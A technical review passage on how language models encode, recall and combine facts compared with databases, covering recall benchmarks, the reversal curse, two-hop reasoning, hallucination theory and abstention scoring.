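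One of the 2,150 facts concerns Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of Friends Again started in 1985 with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The first encoding task gives the model the opening of the band's Wikipedia article, which names the other three musicians, up to the words "along with bassist". The direct questions ask who the bassist was, and the reverse questions ask which band Paterson formed with three people from Friends Again.

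In an invented example, a model completes the passage correctly in seven of eight attempts, so the fact counts as encoded. Without thinking, the model answers each direct question correctly six times but each reverse question only twice. The fact therefore does not count as known, because the model has to pass all four questions.

The fact's profile depends on how the model answers with thinking. If it answers each reverse question correctly at least five times out of eight and still passes the direct questions, the profile is "recall with thinking". If it answers either reverse question correctly four times or fewer, the profile is "recall failure". If the model had passed all four questions without thinking, the profile would have been "direct recall".

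A model that failed both passage tasks would normally be classed as an "encoding failure". If it still passed all four questions with thinking, its profile would be "inference without encoding", which was rare in most models.

The table gives results for five of the 13 models, as percentages of the facts that Calderon and colleagues could grade.

| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled |
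|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, both since superseded, encoded nearly all the facts in the benchmark. When they answered without thinking, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of the facts, even though they had encoded them. Thinking let Gemini 3 Pro recall 58% of these missed facts and GPT-5 64%. Across the models specially trained to think, the figure ranged from 40% to 65%.

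The failure rate of a quarter to a third overstates how often an ordinary question fails, because the definition of knowing a fact also requires the model to answer questions about it in reverse. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and both reverse questions for 74%. The first figure is the relevant one for someone who only wants the bassist's name. The stricter standard is fair for a comparison with databases, since a table that links bands to bassists can be searched from either column.

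Calderon and colleagues conclude that making models larger increases what they store but doesn't necessarily improve access to it. In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts with one billion weights to 23% with 27 billion, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. Some of that rise occurred because a model can only fail to recall facts it has encoded, and the larger models encoded more. Among encoded facts, the share that the models recalled directly rose from about 6% to 47%, so by that measure access improved a good deal with size.

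### Does completing the passage show storage?

The figure of 95% to 98% depends on the assumption that the passage tasks measure storage. A passage of about a hundred words contains many more clues than a short question, and a model might use them to work out an answer it never stored. For example, the article about Love and Money gives the city, the year, the style of music and three of the four musicians.

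Calderon and colleagues made sure that the answer never appears in the part of the passage the model sees. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to reject answers that were easy to guess, such as the country in "Airlink is based in Johannesburg, South Africa", and only 36% of the candidate answers passed the checks. They also discarded questions for which a web search found more than one possible answer.

These precautions make guessing harder without ruling it out. Turning off thinking removes the written reasoning, but a transformer's layers can still combine clues while computing the next token. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether an answer was guessable, but that judgment doesn't measure how often a model without the stored fact would guess it.

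Two results suggest that the tasks mostly measure storage. Gemma 3 1B passed them for only 14.3% of the facts, so most of the answers can't have been guessable from the passages, at least for a small model. (A larger model may be better at guessing as well as storing more.) Thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the unrecalled facts that had passed an encoding task, but fewer than 20% of those that had failed both. That difference would be hard to explain if the tasks had nothing to do with storage.

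Even so, the difference could partly reflect inference, as the researchers acknowledge, because a model that lacks one fact may also lack related facts that would let it infer the answer. Passages about events after the model's training would be a cleaner control. The model can't have stored those facts, so its success rate on them would show how often the context alone is enough.

The 98% figure is for facts from Wikipedia, which developers commonly train models on and whose facts are relatively prominent, so it doesn't mean that a model has encoded 98% of everything in its training data. Encoding is also a weak property by database standards, because a record that comes back only when the user supplies the rest of the page isn't much use to someone who doesn't have the page.

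### Rare facts and reversed questions

Language models can fail to recall obscure facts even when they have stored them. Researchers have long known that models do badly on such facts, but they usually assumed that the models had not stored them. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the obscure facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the obscure ones and 84.6% of the popular ones.

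For the strongest models in the study, obscurity mainly affected recall. The smaller Gemma models also had large gaps in encoding, which fits the older explanation. Page views only roughly indicate how often a fact appears in training text, so the true effect of rarity could be larger.

Reversing the question also made recall harder for 12 of the 13 models, for reasons related to whether different questions share a record. The difficulty mostly disappeared when the questions were multiple-choice, and nine models then did better on reverse questions than on direct ones. Calderon and colleagues infer that models can recognise the link in both directions even when they can't produce the answer.

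Multiple choice is an easier test in other ways, though, because a model can get some questions right by elimination. For example, the options for the reverse question about Bobby Paterson include Friends Again, which a model can rule out because the question mentions that band's former members.

### Why thinking helps

Thinking helps with arithmetic because one step depends on another, but it is less clear why it should help a model recall the name of a bassist. It might make the model's answers more varied, so that at least one of the eight is more likely to be right, or let the model infer the answer from other facts. It could also produce text that works as a better prompt, as the Wikipedia passage does.

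In most of the models trained to think, answers became more consistently correct, so greater variety can't explain the gains. The Gemma models had no such training and were only told to reason step by step. They became more likely to get at least one answer right but less likely to be right nearly every time, so greater variety may explain much of their gain.

Calderon and colleagues favour the explanation that thinking prompts recall better, rather than letting the model infer the answer, since each question asks for a single fact and requires no chain of reasoning. Thinking also helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of obscure facts by 20.1 points and of popular ones by 11.3, and it cut GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

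Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, also found that thinking helps a model recall single facts that are otherwise almost unreachable. Part of the effect comes from related facts that the model writes down on the way to an answer. If the model invents one of those facts, its final answer is more likely to be wrong, which is a risk that database lookups don't have. Choosing lines of thought without invented facts improved accuracy.

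Reasoning models don't by default reason in the way that best helps them recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) concludes this from tests of four models on two sets of factual questions, with and without an added instruction to think step by step. It also concludes that reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, can teach the models to recall more. The most useful reasoning text need not be a logical argument, since any text that helps the model produce the fact will do.

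### Right answers that never come out

Models' probabilities contain more information than the answers considered so far, because a model may give the right answer a high probability and still choose another. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, looked for right answers among the most probable first tokens. When they asked Llama-3-8B about popular entities, they found a match among the top five tokens for 48.3% of questions and among the top hundred for 90.5%.

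The matching rule was very loose. A token counted if it shared three consecutive characters with the right answer, so "ton" would match "Washington". With a hundred tokens to choose from, many matches could be accidental.

A second experiment showed that some answers had been suppressed, but far fewer than one might infer from the 90.5% figure. The prompt had invited models to say "unsure", so Tao and colleagues blocked that reply and made each model continue from its most probable informative token. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the popular entities rose from 9.8% to 13.6%. Llama-3-70B gained the most, from 11.2% to 23%, and Mistral-7B hardly improved.

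*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's knowledge of a question as the share of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer scores higher.

$$K=\frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The value of $K$ depends on where the scores come from. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating an answer or of replying "True" when asked whether that answer is correct. Internal scores can use the vectors inside the network. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher average $K$ than every external score does.

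For the internal score, the researchers trained a probe, a simple linear classifier that reads the model's internal vector for a question and a proposed answer and estimates whether the answer is right. They trained it on examples from about 2,000 separate questions, mostly ones the model could answer, then tested it on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each test question, they used up to 1,000 different sampled answers and added the right one if it was missing.

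One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. The question had two correct and four incorrect candidate answers, which make eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Ranking by the probability of generating each answer put the correct one higher in three pairs, asking the model to verify each answer did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" a probability of only 46.5%, but every wrong answer scored much lower.

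The probe beat every external score for all three models and all four relations. Its average relative gain over the best external score was 40%, with gains of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. In 7.2% of questions, the model also gave that answer a probability below 1%.

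The probe evaluates an answer it is given, so this is closer to recognition than to recall. The experiment also used only one wording of each question. Calderon and colleagues suggest that a better prompt or more context might retrieve some of the knowledge that appears hidden.

Asking the same question many times helps only a little. When Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question and used the probe to pick one, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. When they added the right answer to the candidates wherever it was missing, accuracy reached 32%.

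## Do different questions about a fact draw on the same record?

In a database, the row that lists Paris as the capital of France can be used to answer every question about that capital. If a language model worked the same way, once it learned during training to answer one kind of question about a fact, it would be able to answer the other kinds too, and damage to the stored fact would affect all of its answers about it. Elhelo and colleagues tested both predictions.

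### Following facts through training

One study tested 105 saved copies of OLMo-3-7B, from different points in its training, on 230 facts, such as countries' capitals and the instruments people play. It tested each fact in six formats: completing a plain sentence, filling a blank, answering an open question, picking the right option, picking the wrong option, and judging whether a statement is true. A fact counts as having appeared in a format once the model gives the right answer a high enough probability, averaged over ten wordings and adjusted for guessing. A format counts as learned once a quarter of the facts have appeared in it.

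With a single shared record, a fact should appear in a format as soon as the model has learned that format and can retrieve the fact in some other one. If $E(f,t)$ is the point in training at which fact $f$ appears in format $t$, and $E(t)$ is the point at which the model learns the format, then

$$E(f,t)\le\max\Big(\min_{t'\ne t}E(f,t'),\;E(t)\Big)$$

Suppose a model can answer an open question about the capital of Mali from the 20th saved copy onwards, and has learned to answer multiple-choice questions by the 30th. By then, it should also be able to pick Bamako from a list.

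The fact did not appear on time in 47.9% of the 1,031 fact-format pairs that could test the prediction. The figure was 50.3% for the 32-billion-weight version of the model, but fell to 33.5% with a stricter threshold for retrieval.

Some of these failures could occur even with a shared record. Recognising an answer takes less knowledge than producing it, so a weak record might be enough for multiple choice but not for an open question. Facts that had appeared in one of the two option-picking formats seldom appeared on time in the others, with rates of 3% to 42% outside true-or-false questions. Rates were much higher, at 62% to 94%, for facts the model could already produce by completing a sentence. The remaining failures are harder to explain by a weak record, although in some of them the probability may have fallen just short of the threshold.

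### Switching off the answer to one question

The second experiment looked for the parts of a network that support one fact in one format. It used different models, from the OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families. For each pair of a fact and a format, an optimisation algorithm adjusted a mask, which marks every MLP neuron and attention head as selected or not. The algorithm favoured small selections that met three conditions:

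- Necessary: switching off the selected parts makes the model lose the answer.
- Sufficient: when meaningless letters replace "France" in the prompt, the model recovers the answer if it receives the selected parts' activations from a normal run.
- Specific: neither operation affects the same fact in other formats, or other facts in the same format.

Elhelo and colleagues then tested the masks on wordings and facts they had not used in the search. For countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, switching off the selected parts lowered accuracy on the target pair of fact and format by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by 8% at most. Restoring the activations recovered 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost when the country's name was missing. The largest model, Gemma-2-27B, showed the same pattern.

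These results count against a simple design in which each format has its own machinery for reading from one common store. In that design, damage to the machinery would affect every fact in that format, and damage to the store would affect the fact in every format, but neither happened.

However, the search penalised any selection that affected other formats. If an answer depended on a shared record plus a few parts used only for that question, the search would select those few parts and leave out the shared record. Elhelo and colleagues at first didn't allow the masks for one fact to overlap. When they dropped that rule, two masks still shared only about 5% of their neurons, but the penalty still applied and partly accounts for the low overlap. Testing on new wordings shows that the masks aren't flukes of particular prompts, but it doesn't address this problem.

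The sufficiency test has a similar gap, because the restored activations come from a run in which the model saw the word "France" and may carry an answer that other weights retrieved. Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that parts outside a mask may also contribute. They used only facts that the models recalled reliably in every format, which excludes most obscure facts.

The masks show that a model can lose a fact for one kind of question and keep it for the others, which can't happen with a single database row. The questions could still share some of what the model stores, though. The training test is better evidence on that point because nobody had to search for its result.

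The masks also suggest that written reasoning helps with recall by drawing on what the model has stored for several formats. On questions about which country a landmark is in, switching off the parts for the format in use lowered Gemma-2-9B's accuracy by 20% to 72% when it answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. Switching off the parts for the most damaging other format lowered accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers, but by 11% to 31% with reasoning. However, a longer text also gives any damage more chances to do harm.

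### The reversal curse

A user can search a database table from either column. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models allow the same. They finetuned GPT-3 on invented facts, each worded in 30 ways. Some facts always appeared with the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others always with the description first.

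After training on facts with the description before the name, the largest GPT-3 produced the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. For facts with the name first, it scored 50.0% in the trained direction and 0.0% in reverse. In reverse, the right name was no more probable than a random one. Adding other facts in both orders to the training data, so that the model could learn that such statements are reversible, made no difference.

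The models don't lack the logic, because they can reverse a statement that is in the prompt. The failure comes from what next-token training changes. Training on "A is B" raises $p(B\mid A)$, but the reverse question depends on $p(A\mid B)$. Probability theory connects the two:

$$p(A\mid B)=\frac{p(B\mid A)\,p(A)}{p(B)}$$

The network calculates $p(A\mid B)$ in a separate run that starts from B, not with this formula. The training loss on "A is B" doesn't depend on that run. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" may add information about B to the model's representation of A without adding information about A to its representation of B.

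The linear memory described earlier is one-way for a similar reason. If it stores a single pair as $W=vk^{\top}$, then

$$Wk=v\,(k\cdot k),\qquad Wv=v\,(k\cdot v)$$

Multiplying $W$ by the key retrieves the value, but the lookup doesn't work in reverse, because multiplying $W$ by the value gives only a scaled copy of the value. Recovering the key would require multiplying by the transposed matrix, $W^{\top}$, which a transformer's MLP layer doesn't do.

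Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It could name the parent 79% of the time, as with Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Given a parent's name, it identified the child only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because they didn't know in which orders GPT-4 had seen the names in training, and OpenAI may have trained it to avoid discussing private individuals. But Meta's Llama models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming parents than children.

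Changing how a model is trained can reduce the problem. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved performance on reversed questions. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored 0%. The paper's new finetuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

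Large training sets also state many facts in both orders, which may be why recent models such as GPT-5 have a much smaller gap between the two directions on Wikipedia facts. But a model that learns each direction from separate sentences may have two one-way associations.

### Facts that a model has memorised but can't use

Even without a reversal, a model can memorise a text and be unable to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied this using six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on all the biographies, finetuned them on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

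A model trained on one biography per person could reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 96.6% when the training data had five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order. A larger model trained on one biography per person still failed to answer the questions after 1,350 passes over each biography.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict each attribute from the model's internal vectors at different points in a biography. In models trained on one biography per person, a classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name. The model had learned to predict Meta from all the preceding text, in effect "born on October 2, 1996, studied at MIT, therefore works at Meta". A question that gave only Anya's name lacked the other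 details this prediction relied on. Classifiers did better on birth dates, which always came straight after the person's name, identifying them 33% of the time. In models trained on varied biographies, classifiers could identify nearly all six attributes as soon as the person's name had appeared.

This is a plausible cause of the recall failures on Wikipedia facts, where models could complete a passage but not answer a question about it. Facts that appear in only a few wordings would be especially vulnerable. Including questions and answers in the first stage of training also raised accuracy, to 86.6%, even with one biography per person. Developers now apply the other remedy, rewording, to real text. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) trained models on Nemotron-CC, a large collection of web text that includes passages rewritten by language models.

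In a companion paper, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) took models that could answer the direct questions almost perfectly and asked them questions that a database could easily answer from the same row, such as whether a person was born in an even-numbered month. After training on 10,000 people, a model answered this question correctly 75.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it wrote the month first, it was right 94.2% of the time.

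Comparisons were even harder. The researchers made up a ranking of 100 subjects of study and asked which of two people had the higher-ranked one. After training on 50,000 people, the model scored 53.9%, barely better than guessing, but it scored 99.6% when it wrote down both subjects first. A database also reads stored values before comparing them, but it doesn't need to output them. Some models could give a full birth date but not the year alone, because the training text always put the month and day before the year.

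Searching by attribute failed almost completely. Given all six of a person's attributes, the models could not produce even the first name unless the training biographies had put some attributes before the name. Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that language models "cannot be used as databases". That is fair for models trained on every fact in one direction only, but too strong for models whose training text contains both directions. What those models can retrieve still depends on what their text included.

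In their tests from 2023 and 2024, GPT-4 could produce the sentence after a given one in *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9% of the time, but the sentence before it only 0.8% of the time. The Bible was an exception, because GPT-4 could find the previous verse by writing down the verse number, subtracting one and reciting the verse with that number. Verse numbers appear both before and after verses in online text, so they work much like a database key.

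### Combining two facts

A two-hop question requires two facts, and the answer to the first is the subject of the second. Models can often answer such questions by writing out the intermediate step, so researchers test whether they can also combine the facts internally and answer directly. Success on real facts is hard to interpret, because the training text may contain the answer to the combined question.

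In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided this by teaching models invented facts in separate documents, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. To teach the models to combine such facts, they also trained them on two-hop questions about other people. The models, which included GPT-4o and the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, learned the individual facts and could combine them when they wrote out their reasoning. When they had to say where Russ's spouse was born without writing out their reasoning, they did no better than chance.

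Llama 3 did have some success combining two facts when they had appeared in the same training document, when both were in the prompt, or when only the first was new. For example, after learning the favourite programming languages of invented people, it could sometimes say who had created each person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, it answered about 20% of the combined questions correctly, compared with about 65% of direct questions about the second fact. No earlier text could have contained the combined answers, so the model must have joined the facts itself.

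Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer an explanation based on an eight-layer transformer trained on artificial facts. The model learned to combine two facts in new ways if the second had already served as the second step in another training example, but failed if it had seen the second fact only on its own. When a model learns a fact on its own, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers pass it on. In a two-hop question, the lower layers look up the first fact, and the upper layers have never learned to look up the second.

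This fits the results for Llama 3. Its original training could have included many examples in which a fact about a programming language was the second step, but none that used Hay's birthplace. Zhang and colleagues also found a remedy, which was to make the upper and lower halves of the network share weights and run the input through twice, so that the second lookup could use the same weights as the first. The looped model then succeeded on every kind of new combination they tested.

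Much larger models can join stored facts, but unreliably. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models on Wikidata facts that each model knew, with written reasoning turned off. From memory, the models correctly answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions, which require joining two facts, and at most 12% of questions with four or more hops. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, among 16 irrelevant chains of facts, they correctly answered at least 94% of questions with up to three hops. The models' main difficulty is therefore combining facts that come from their weights.

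Models can fail to combine facts even when the prompt contains them. Allen-Zhu trained models with up to eight billion weights on a trillion tokens, using only the first stage of training. Short prompts gave the birth years of three people and said that three others were each born in the same year as one of them. Asked for the birth year of someone in the second group, most of the models did little better than the 33.3% expected from guessing. By contrast, *Think Fast* (2026) reports that the best models can reliably track data over five or six hops without written reasoning.

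### One join, step by step

Balesni and colleagues invented people such as Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, whose favourite programming language is Scala. To look up the creator of her favourite language, a database joins the row (Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, favourite language, Scala) to the row (Scala, creator, Martin Odersky) in another table. Both tables store the identical value "Scala", so the output of one query can be used as the input to the other.

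A network that answers directly has to do all this in one pass through its layers. The lower layers must turn Nadia's name and the words "favourite programming language" into a vector that represents Scala, and higher layers must use that vector to retrieve Odersky. If the weights that link Scala to Odersky are only in the lower layers, the vector forms too late for those weights to act on it.

The order of the layers can't be the whole problem. If facts were spread evenly through the network, about half of all pairs would be in the right order by luck, yet the models that learned two new facts performed at chance. Balesni and colleagues also forced Llama 3 to learn the first facts in its lower layers and the second facts higher up, and it still failed. A database can use the same string as the answer to one query and the input to the next, but they suspect that a vector suited to producing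 the word "Scala" as an answer is a poor substitute for the vector the network builds when it reads "Scala".

A correct answer doesn't show that the network took the two steps in order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) decoded the internal vectors of Llama 3 on two-hop questions it answered correctly. At the last token of the question, the final answer first became readable at layer 10.1 on average, and the intermediate entity at layer 11.8. A join would need the intermediate entity first. The model may not use everything that researchers can read from its vectors, but this order suggests that it sometimes takes a more direct route from the first entity to the last.

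Writing out "Scala" gets around both obstacles. The word becomes part of the prompt, and the network processes it from the first layer upwards, just as it did when it learned who created the language. The written word plays the same role as the column that the two tables share. The database can also use the same two rows to run the join backwards, from Odersky to everyone whose favourite language he created. But a network that has only read that Nadia's favourite language is Scala can't reliably get from Scala back to Nadia, even when it writes out the steps.

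## How does a network answer when it holds no record?

Where a database would return an empty result, a transformer still gives every token a probability above zero, because the softmax function turns a token's score $z_i$ into

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The network always gives some token the highest probability, even when it learned nothing in training about the answer. The model can still reply "I don't know", but that reply is also a string of tokens and has to compete with the names and dates that usually follow such a question.

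Similar inputs tend to produce similar outputs, so a network's answer about a new subject depends on what that subject resembles.

### Guessing from a name

Poerner and colleagues argued in *E-BERT* (2019) that BERT owed part of its score on the LAMA benchmark to the spelling of names. It could guess, for example, that a person with an Italian-sounding name speaks Italian. When they removed facts that were easy to guess this way, the score dropped sharply. They also compared the native languages that several models gave for French-speaking actors, who are a good test because a foreign-sounding surname can suggest the wrong language.

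Cao and colleagues describe other cues in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021). For relations such as "part of", the subject's name sometimes contains the answer, as "Apple Watch" contains "Apple". The prompt template can also favour certain answers before anyone fills in a subject. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* mentions a hypothesis from Dufter and colleagues that a model may pick the word of the right type whose vector is closest to the subject's. That would be a similarity search, with no stored link between the subject and the answer.

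A careful curator wouldn't fill in a database field based on a surname, but next-token training rewards using any cue that makes the right word more probable on average. A model that ignored surnames would therefore predict less accurately.

### Why accurate prediction leads to invented answers

Some facts, such as a birthday, can't be inferred from a person's name. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. The model still gave three different dates, all wrong.

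Researchers call a plausible but false statement a hallucination. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a model that has learned to match the statistics of its training text must hallucinate at a certain rate, even if that text contains no errors. Their proof concerns arbitrary facts, which can't be inferred from patterns in the data.

Birthdays make a convenient example. Suppose the training text states 1,000 birthdays. Of these statements, 200 are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else, and the other 800 are about people like Einstein, whose birthdays come up repeatedly. The argument has three steps:

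1. Estimate how much is missing. If someone removed one of the 1,000 statements at random, there would be a 20% chance that none of the others gave that person's birthday. By the same reasoning, about 20% of the birthday statements in new text will be about people whose birthdays the training text never gave. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.
2. Match the statistics. A model that imitates real text has to give about 20% of its probability for birthday statements to these unseen birthdays.
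3. Count the errors. The model has no way to tell which date is right, and each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. Nearly all of that 20% therefore goes to false statements: $0.2\times 364/365\approx 19.9\%$.

The count of 200 people who appear once serves only to estimate how many others are missing from the training data. The predicted errors concern those missing people, and the model may well have stored the birthdays of the 200.

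The second step depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if the statements it favours make up the same share of its output as they do of real text. Pretraining pushes a model towards this, because if the model gave those statements too much or too little total probability, rescaling that total would lower its training loss.

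Kalai and colleagues extended the proof to models that answer prompts and sometimes reply "I don't know". Let $s$ be the share of the $N$ training examples that give a birthday found nowhere else, and let $\delta$ measure miscalibration. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate of a base model, which has had only pretraining, satisfies

$$\text{err}\ \ge\ s-\frac{2}{364}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

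The "20% once, 20% wrong" rule needs a lot of data. With $s=0.2$ and perfect calibration, the formula guarantees an error rate of at least about 18% for 100 million examples and at least about 7.7% for a million, but it guarantees nothing for the 1,000 statements above. The bound can't be much higher than $s$, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learning method whose error rate stays close to $s$.

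"Why Language Models Hallucinate" shows that a language model's error rate when generating statements is at least roughly twice its error rate when classifying an equal mix of true and false ones. The model acts as a classifier by accepting any statement whose probability exceeds a threshold. No classifier can do better than chance on birthdays missing from the training data, so nearly every date the model generates for them is wrong. The inequality also covers mistakes that don't come from missing facts, such as miscounting the letters in a word, which the model makes because it is poor at the task.

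### What the bound does not cover

Kalai and Vempala assume that each training document is an independent sample with at most one claim, that all the claims are true, and that unseen claims are, on average, equally likely to be true. Real training text contains errors, and users ask questions unlike those in the text, so false answers should be more common in practice. For some relations, though, unseen claims are not equally likely to be true. A surname may offer a clue to a birthplace, for example, so a model can give fewer false answers than the bound suggests.

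The bound also doesn't explain some of the best-known failures. In one case, lawyers paid a $5,000 fine for submitting research that cited invented court cases. Kalai and Vempala point out that references to publications usually appear in several places, because authors and indexes advertise them, so statistically a model doesn't have to invent titles. They suggest limited capacity as one possible cause. The model may also fail to recall something it has encoded, which looks the same to the user.

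Later theoretical work separates the claim that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate from the claim about how often it must do so. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one version of the bound weakens as the training set grows relative to the number of unseen statements, until it guarantees nothing. Kalai and Vempala removed this dependence on size by adding an assumption about how probable the unseen facts are. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tried to turn the bound into an equation for predicting real hallucination rates. They settled for the qualitative relationship because the coefficients varied so much with the data and the type and size of model.

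The word "must" in the 2023 title applies only to calibrated models. To show that hallucination isn't inevitable, Kalai and colleagues describe a system that combines a question-answer database with a calculator. It answers a fixed list of questions and any well-formed sum, and it replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never makes anything up, but it would predict ordinary text very poorly. A model can therefore get closer to a database's "no entry" by predicting text less accurately. Training after pretraining can move a model in that direction. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

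### Scoring that rewards a guess

Benchmarks have given developers a reason not to push models very far towards admitting ignorance. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a random guess at a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than abstaining does. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave partial credit at best.

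They propose telling the model in the prompt how confident it should be before it answers. If the threshold is $t$, a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. With a chance $p$ of being right, answering pays when

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0,\quad\text{that is, when } p>t$$

At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points.

Hackaday's *Your LLM Won't Stop Lying Any Time Soon* (2025) objects that rewarding "I don't know" in training may eventually produce a useless model that gives no other reply. That could happen if abstaining earned as much as a right answer. But under the proposed rule, a model that always abstains scores zero, and it can do better by answering whenever $p$, its chance of being right, is above the threshold. Estimating $p$ for each question is the harder problem.

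*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 questions from 42 subject areas. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a wrong answer lowers the score and declining to answer doesn't. The paper also reports a hallucination rate, defined differently from the one in the theorem. It is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right, including those it declined or answered in part.

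In the first results from a new reliability benchmark, late in 2025, only four of 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3 Pro led with a net score of 13, even though its hallucination rate was 88%.

Models have improved a good deal since then. In October 2026 a revised version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists net scores of 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1. Claude had the highest accuracy, at 68%, so its net score implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and declined or partly answered only about 10%. Gemini's hallucination rate was 11%, which together with its net score implies that it got about 59% right and under 5% wrong, and declined or partly answered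 the other 37%.

The model that recalled the most therefore did not have the lowest hallucination rate. But a lower hallucination rate does not require lower accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on the revised test, at 4%.

Some of the incentives have changed too. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% in the company's main index and the avoidance of hallucination a weight of 5%. For a model that gets 60% of the questions right and has a hallucination rate of 10%, one more guess then raises the expected score only if it has a better than 59% chance of being right. The weights therefore create an implicit confidence threshold, and Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks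 to state such thresholds openly. Other parts of the index still give credit only for correct answers.

### Known and unknown names

To abstain at the right times, a model needs some internal sign that a fact is missing. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found one in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

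They then used sparse autoencoders to break down the residual stream at the last token of each name into many separate directions. Each direction received a score,

$$s=f_{\text{known}}-f_{\text{unknown}}$$

where the two terms are the shares of known and unknown entities that activated it. A few directions in the middle layers separated the groups well across all four types of entity. One responded to "12 Angry Men" and "Michael Jordan", and another to "20 Angry Men" and "Michael Joordan".

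These directions also affect what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" direction in the smallest Gemma 2 chat model, it declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities and could also be made to decline one about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" direction made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The vectors they added were about twice as long as the residual stream, so these experiments don't show how much influence the directions normally have. In a better test, they altered the weights so that no layer could write to the "unknown" direction, and the model declined far fewer questions. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

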